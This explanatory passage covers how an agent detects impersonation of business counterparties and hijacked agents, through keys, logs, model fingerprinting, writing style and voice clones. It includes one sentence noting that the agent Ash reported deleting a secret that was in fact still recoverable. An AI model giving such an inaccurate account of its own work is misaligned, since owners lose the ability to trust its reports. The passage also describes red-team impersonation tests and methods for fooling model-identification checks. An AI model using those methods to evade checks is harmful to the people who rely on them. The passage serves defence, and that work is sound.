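An agent can compare each contact with what it has stored about the counterparty: its key and account ID, its entry in any public log, its usual channel and requests, and the way it writes and behaves. The later items on this list are weaker evidence, but they may be the only evidence that a counterparty's agent has been hijacked, because a hijacked agent still passes every check of keys and accounts. A weak signal is often enough to justify a phone call, though rarely enough to justify cutting the counterparty off.

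### The signals in order of strength

Suppose Ana's agent has bought bolts from the sales agent of Marlow Fasteners for a year.

A changed key or account ID is the clearest signal, because a program can detect it by comparing two strings. A different account ID reveals a look-alike contact using Marlow's name. A changed key can mean key substitution or an account takeover, though most key changes have innocent causes.

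An unexpected entry in a key transparency log means someone has registered another key for Marlow's account. Ana's agent can see that the entry is new, but only Marlow can check whether the key is its own.

A message on a new channel is weaker evidence of the sender's identity than one on the usual channel. If Marlow has always used email and a message in its name now arrives on Telegram, Marlow may have a new system, or an impostor may be using Telegram because it can't access the email account. Ana's agent can ask on the old channel whether Marlow opened the new one. Ash could have used the same check to catch the impostor posing as Chris.

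An unusual request can reveal any kind of impersonation, because attackers usually want something that the real counterparty wouldn't ask for. Ana's agent can compare a request with Marlow's delegation credential and past requests. Nguyen and Husain's simulation used fixed rules for writes to another organisation's data, repeated transactions and bulk reads. But an attacker who has read the old correspondence can ask for something ordinary, such as payment of another invoice of the usual size.

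A change in style or behaviour comes last because honest counterparties change too, and attackers can imitate them.

In the table, "often", "sometimes" and "rarely" are rough judgements.

| Signal | Key substitution | Look-alike contact | Account takeover | Hijacked agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed key | Yes | No, since there is no pin | Only if the takeover creates a key | No |
| Different account ID | No | Yes | No | No |
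| Unexpected log entry | Yes, if the false key is in the log | No | Only if the takeover registers a key | No |
| New channel | Rarely | Often | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Unusual request | Often | Often | Often | Often |
| Change in style or behaviour | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Behaviour sometimes, style rarely |

### Two agents ask a suspect account to confirm itself

Shapira and colleagues describe a test in which a researcher emailed the agents Doug and Mira from his personal address, claiming to be their owner, Andy. He wrote that an impostor had taken over Andy's email and Discord accounts, and told the agents to ignore the "fake Andy" until the real one had recovered his credentials.

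Both agents refused, correctly, because the story was false. But they confirmed their decision by asking on Discord, where Andy's account replied "I am still me, your creator". Both agents treated this as proof, even though a thief in control of the account would have sent much the same reply.

A likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence. Here it is the probability of seeing the evidence if there is an impostor, divided by the probability if there isn't. Whoever controls Andy's account would almost certainly answer "yes, it's me" in both cases, so the ratio is about 1 and the answer doesn't help the agent detect an impostor.

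The agents also treated their agreement as reassurance. One remarked on Discord that the other had caught the trick too, and called this "good redundancy". But both had relied on the same Discord account, so if a thief had controlled it, both would have been wrong.

To check independently, Doug needed a channel that somebody with Andy's email and Discord passwords could not use. The agents in this study had a web control panel that required a separate token. Doug could have asked both the Discord account and the writer of the email to leave a message there. This would have distinguished the real Andy from a thief, unless the thief had also stolen the token or could reset it by email. Asking a colleague who could walk over to Andy's desk to check with him would also have worked. Shapira and colleagues note that agents often can't reach a trusted person outside the platforms that may be compromised.

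The refusal was also risky. When the researcher offered a photograph and answers to personal questions, Doug replied, "If I accept those, I'm letting you define what counts as proof." This was sound, because a thief who had read Andy's email might know the answers. But if the story had been true, the thief would have kept control of both agents, and each attempt by the real Andy to get back in would have looked like another attack. Mira had listed a real compromise as one of three possible explanations, but didn't pursue it.

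Andy could have prevented this by arranging a recovery method in advance, such as a code on paper or two named colleagues who could vouch for him. During that check, the agents could have paused irreversible actions for both claimants. A short pause does little harm if the claim is false. It should expire after a fixed time, and repeating an unsupported claim should not restart it. Otherwise, any stranger could keep blocking an agent's irreversible actions by sending more emails.

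### Recognising the model behind an agent

If Marlow's agent suddenly runs on a different model, someone else's agent may be using its account. Asking the agent which model it runs is unreliable. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) found that DeepSeek's model called itself ChatGPT in 64% of new conversations. Researchers therefore look for habits in a model's behavior instead of relying on what it says about itself.

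*Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) identifies models by their one-word answers to questions such as "Name a smell". Models mostly give similar answers, but each repeats some unusual ones, such as "petrichor" where most models answer "lavender". The method counts how often each model gives each answer, then finds the model most likely to have produced a new set of answers. Suppose model A answered "petrichor" six times in eight tries and model B never in eight tries. The method adds 0.1 to every count so that no answer has zero probability. With 20 possible answers, the probabilities are 6.1/10 = 0.61 for A and 0.1/10 = 0.01 for B, so one "petrichor" favours A by 61 to 1.

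Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, tested whether a service runs the model it claims by asking it for random numbers, colours, coin flips and similar things in four languages. Other tests are based on what agents do. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, gave coding agents tasks that showed how they check their edits, recover from failures and handle conflicting requirements. Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, recorded the clicks, scrolls and pauses of agents visiting websites.

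| Test | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Parikh, 40 answers | Identified the right model out of 94 in 92.5% of cases | A system prompt lowered accuracy by 6 to 16 points |
| Bruckner, all questions | 7.3% equal error rate | For 10 of 34 pairs of providers serving the same model, the answers differed as much as those of different models |
| Wang and colleagues | 91% to 99% correct among 24 known models | About 80% balanced accuracy once the test included unknown models |
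| Lugoloobi and colleagues | F1 score of up to 96% among 14 known models | Close to chance when the software around the model changed |

(The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where a test rejects genuine models as often as it accepts false ones. F1 combines missed cases and false matches in one score.)

Services sometimes run a different model from the one they advertise. Parikh spent $7.20 checking 96 services that sold access to 13 open models, and 92 matched the model they claimed. Of the other four, one was serving Google's Gemma 4 under the name of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, one appeared to be the right model with its reasoning turned off, and two remained unexplained.

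A mid-conversation swap is harder to detect because the new model picks up the style of the earlier messages. When DeepSeek's model took over from Claude Sonnet after four turns, Tian's classifier detected 72% of its replies, down from 97%. For Claude Haiku, a cheaper model from the same company, the rate fell from 87% to 54%.

A genuine model's answers also change over a long conversation. Gemma's most common "random" digit changed from 3 to 7. A test based on random numbers and calibrated on conversations that had just started wrongly flagged the real Sonnet in 28% of long sessions and the real Gemma in all of them.

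Tian proposes sending the same conversation to the genuine model several times and checking whether the suspect reply stands out. With four comparison replies, a genuine reply has a one-in-five chance of ranking as the most suspicious, so the test combines several turns. After four turns, it caught 81% of substitutes and wrongly flagged 5.6% of honest sessions, a likelihood ratio of about 14. The 16 comparison replies cost about $0.45 for Sonnet.

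This works well for a customer checking a provider. Ana could use it on the model behind her own agent, but not easily on the one behind Marlow's, because the comparison needs the same settings and she doesn't know Marlow's private instructions. These tests probably won't expose a hijacked agent, because it still runs its usual model.

### Legitimate updates and deliberate imitation

The ratio of 14 is for detecting a change of model. The ratio for detecting impersonation is lower if honest counterparties sometimes change models and some impostors use the same model as the counterparty. Suppose Marlow updates its model four times a year and contacts Ana's agent weekly, so that 4 of 52 honest contacts come from a new model. If 80% of impostors would use a different model and the test performs as well as Tian's, it flags about 66% of impostors and 11% of honest contacts, a ratio of about 6.

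Marlow can raise the ratio again by announcing each update beforehand in a signed message, as servers can do with new keys. Ana's agent would then expect the change and record the new model's habits. The announcement doesn't help if an attacker can sign with Marlow's key.

Smaller differences in how companies run the same model are easier to allow for. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that learns its threshold from many legitimate set-ups. The test met its false-alarm target on all 26 ordinary honest services, and it could detect a provider even when that provider used another model for only 10% of requests. It would still flag a full replacement of the model as a substitution.

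An attacker can also train a model to pass the test. In *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) tuned a small Gemma model to imitate a larger one. Before tuning, one recognition method mistook the small model for the larger one in 12% of tests. After tuning, it did so in 95%, slightly more often than it recognised the real larger model (92%). The tuned model passed a statistical comparison of the two models' answers only 23% of the time. The researchers assumed that the attacker knew the method and the type of questions, and they tested only small, older models.

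The attacker may not need to imitate the genuine model to pass a test. Tian trained a simple program that recognised 98% of common test questions and wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary requests. A dishonest service could use such a program to send test questions to the genuine model and everything else to a cheap one. Ana's agent would therefore do better to judge ordinary work, such as the way Marlow's agent prepares quotes.

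### Recognising a writer

If the counterparty is a person, Ana's agent can compare a suspicious message with that person's earlier ones. In *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, Zeng and Nini (2026) gave GPT-4o samples of people's emails, text messages or tweets and had it rewrite another text in each person's style. Six methods for checking authorship rejected most of the imitations, though with the least confidence for emails.

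Two of the methods rejected the imitations more reliably than they rejected genuine texts by other people. GPT-4o used a more varied vocabulary and repeated itself less than the people it imitated, so these methods may partly have been detecting machine writing. If so, they could also reject a genuine email from Bob that a chatbot had tidied up.

Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, gave six newer models sample reviews by 100 Amazon customers. Each model wrote new reviews imitating each customer's style, and an authorship program measured whether they were close enough to count as the same person's work. Five of the models each succeeded at most 2.5% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5% of the time, largely by copying. With each of two prompts, around 700 of its sentences matched the samples exactly, whereas the customers'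 own reviews shared only 58 sentences with one another.

Gemini's copying doesn't count as imitating style, but a fraudster could still use copied text. Someone who has taken over Bob's account may have his old messages, and a copied "Thanks, speak soon" looks as much like Bob's writing as the original. Gupta and Ishihara also cite a 2025 study by Alperin and colleagues, in which more elaborate attacks succeeded in impersonating writers up to 78% of the time.

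Gupta and Ishihara's program can also mistake an honest writer for an impostor. It placed two texts by the same person closer together than two by different people about 96% of the time. If the distances follow bell curves, it would misjudge about 1 pair in 10 at the best threshold. As a rough guide, a mismatch in style is then about 10 times as likely from a simple imitation as from the real counterparty, 7 times as likely from Gemini's copying, and twice as likely from an attack that succeeds 78% of the time. The reviews were also around 700 words long, and a two-line payment request gives a program much less text to compare.

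### Recognising a voice

Listeners are poor at spotting cloned voices. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports a listening game in which 1,768 people recognised 71.2% of fake recordings but only 64.1% of real ones. They recognised 61.3% of the fakes from commercial services. In 2021 the figures were 72.9% for all fakes and 72.7% for real recordings, so people had mainly become more suspicious of real voices.

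A person's judgment that a recording is fake therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 2 (0.712/0.359). The participants mostly didn't know the speakers, but familiarity may not help much. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) cites a study in which people who knew a professor's voice correctly recognised a clone of it only 37% of the time.

Experts also have trouble detecting cloned voices. Malinka, Firc and colleagues (2026), in *Same Speaker, Not Human*, tested two of the three people who routinely compare voices for criminal cases in the Czech Republic. In recordings fully cloned with the 2024 version of the commercial service ElevenLabs, they caught 65% of English sentences and 63% of Czech ones. In Czech, one examiner recognised every genuine sentence but caught only 4 of 16 cloned ones, while the other caught all 16 cloned sentences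 but mistook 11 of 16 genuine ones for fakes.

One examiner then analysed the Czech recordings with the usual forensic tools. For two of the four full ElevenLabs clones, the software gave about as much support to the claim that the real person was speaking as it did for genuine recordings, and the examiner didn't flag either clone as synthetic. The software measures how similar two voices are, so a good clone can score highly. Each clone needed about three minutes of the person's speech.

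Detection programs can do much better, but only for some cloning systems. Müller and Choong's detector was right 94.5% of the time. In *RVCBench* (2026), a benchmark for voice cloning, a detector called AASIST had an equal error rate of 0% for one cloning system and 57%, worse than chance, for another.

If Ana calls Marlow to check a payment, she is protected mainly by dialling a number she already had. A familiar voice on an incoming call gives her little protection.

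### When is a call worth making?

Suppose 1 request in about 10,000 comes from an impostor. Ana's agent then sees two independent signals, with likelihood ratios of 50 and 20. It multiplies the prior odds by both:

(1/10,000) × 50 × 20 = 1/10.

Odds of 1 to 10 are a probability of 1/11, or about 9%. If the request puts $5,000 at risk, the expected loss is about $455, which justifies a call that costs $2. But the request is ten times more likely to be genuine than fake, so the agent shouldn't accuse Marlow or delete its pin.

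In general, a call is worth making if

p × L > c,

where p is the probability of impersonation, L is the loss and c is the cost of the call. This assumes that the call always exposes an impostor. With $5,000 at stake and a $2 call, p only has to exceed 1 in 2,500, which takes a combined likelihood ratio of about 4. An unexplained change of model, with a ratio of 6, would just be enough. A listener's feeling that a voice sounds fake would not. For payments above $20,000, the call is worth making even without any signal.

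Should the agent wait for both signals? Suppose the stronger one appears in 50% of impersonations and 1% of honest requests, and the weaker one in 60% and 3%. Among 10,000 honest requests and one impersonation:

| Rule | Calls about honest requests | Chance of catching the impostor | Cost of calls | Expected loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call if either signal appears | 397 | 80% | About $800 | $4,000 |
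| Call only if both appear | 3 | 30% | About $7 | $1,500 |

Calling when either signal appears saves more money, but nearly all of the calls are false alarms. A clerk who has made 300 pointless calls may stop listening carefully, and then the 80% will fall. An automated check, such as a message to the old channel, could handle the cases with one signal, so that the clerk calls only when both appear.

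### Signals that share a cause

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the signals are independent among impostors and among honest counterparties. Innocent events can break this assumption. If Marlow hires a new company to run its sales agent, the key and the writing style may change on the same day. Suppose the second signal appears in 60% of impersonations that show the first, but also in half of the honest cases that show it. Its ratio is then 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 instead of 20. The combined ratio is 60, the probability of impersonation is about 0.6%, and the expected loss is $30. A call is still worthwhile, but stopping all business with Marlow is much harder to justify.

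Reassuring signals are more dangerous because an attacker can choose them. Suppose that after the 9% alarm, Ana's agent sees that the key is correct, the style is familiar, and a confirming email came from Marlow's usual address. It gives each fact a ratio of 1/10 and multiplies them, which lowers the odds from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10,000. The expected loss is now $0.50, so the agent skips the call.

But an attacker who controls the computer Marlow uses for its sales agent and email can produce all three facts, so once the agent knows the first, the other two add almost no evidence. The correct odds are about 1 in 100 and the expected loss is about $50, so the agent should still call. Doug and Mira made the same mistake when they treated their agreement as extra evidence.

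Before counting two signals separately, an agent can ask whether one stolen password or compromised machine would explain both. If so, it should count only the stronger signal.

### Responding to an alarm

There appears to be no test of a complete response procedure. The failures described so far suggest this order:

1. **Pause risky actions.** Ana's agent stops payments, changes to records, and the release of confidential files for this counterparty. It also tells any other agents that are working on the same request. In Nguyen and Husain's simulation, the check of an agent's configuration happened only where a request first entered the system, so agents further along would not have noticed the problem.
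2. **Keep the old pin.** The agent stores a new key beside the old one and marks it as unverified. If it replaced the old pin, the real Marlow would look like the intruder on its next contact.
3. **Check through a channel agreed earlier.** Ana calls the number she stored before the alarm and asks a person at Marlow about the specific request. If she asks only whether the agent is genuine, the answer may be an honest "yes" even though somebody has hijacked it.
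4. **Tell the owner.** The agent reports what it observed, such as "new key and new bank account", and what it has paused. If the suspect is the owner, it uses the recovery contacts.
5. **Review recent actions.** The review goes back to the last contact that someone verified, because the impersonation may have started long before the alarm. It should use system records, not the agent's own summary. Ash reported that it had deleted a secret when the data was still recoverable.
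6. **Readmit or exclude.** If Marlow confirms the change, the agent pins the new key and starts again with low limits. If an attacker was involved, it revokes the old key, open sessions and any credentials it issued. A hijacked agent also needs clean instructions and memory, because a new key would leave the attacker's instructions in place.

Refusing to deal with a partner whose certificates have been revoked can be effective if everyone does it. When organisations in Nguyen and Husain's simulation did this, the share of that partner's attacks they stopped rose from 37% to 93%.

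If nobody at Marlow answers, the pause continues and the agent can still handle harmless requests, such as questions about delivery dates.

### Protecting the trust records

These checks all depend on records that an attacker may have changed, including pins, allowlists, phone numbers, notes about past requests, and logs. If an impostor has tricked Ana's agent into replacing Marlow's phone number with their own, Ana will reach the impostor when she calls to check.

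One test by Shapira and colleagues came close to this kind of attack. A researcher who had obtained emails from the agent Jarvis claimed that one of them contained a wrong bank account number. He urged Jarvis to edit the stored email directly, pointing out that Jarvis and the email server shared the same storage. Jarvis refused several times, but it had the technical means to make the change, so the record was safe only as long as Jarvis kept refusing.

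Claude Code accepts changes to its allowlist only from a command typed in the terminal. Pins and agreed phone numbers need similar protection, where the model can propose a change but ordinary software applies it only after the owner approves it through a separate login.

Logs need different protection because the agent adds to them all day. Nguyen and Husain's system keeps a signed, hash-chained log of every action it allows, with the identity and model responsible. As in Keybase's chain of signed statements, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

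hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁).

If an intruder changes entry 40, its hash no longer matches the one stored with entry 41. But the intruder could recompute every later hash or delete the newest entries. The owner can expose either by regularly copying the latest hash to another machine. The agent also should not have access to the key that signs the log. The log should include refused requests, such as the failed attempts to pose as Chris.

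A hash chain shows that nobody has changed an entry since the owner last copied the hash, but not that the entry was true. If a hijacked agent gave Ana's agent a false phone number in March, the log will keep that number unchanged. Each record therefore needs a source and a date, such as "number from the signed contract, checked by Ana on 4 February". After an alarm, the agent can set aside everything it learned from the suspect since the last verified contact.

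Restoring a backup works only if it predates the attack, and it may be hard to tell when the attack began if the attacker was as patient as Jia Tan. If Ana can't tell, she has to rebuild Marlow's entry from sources the agent could never edit, such as the paper contract and her bank's record of payments that Marlow confirmed receiving.
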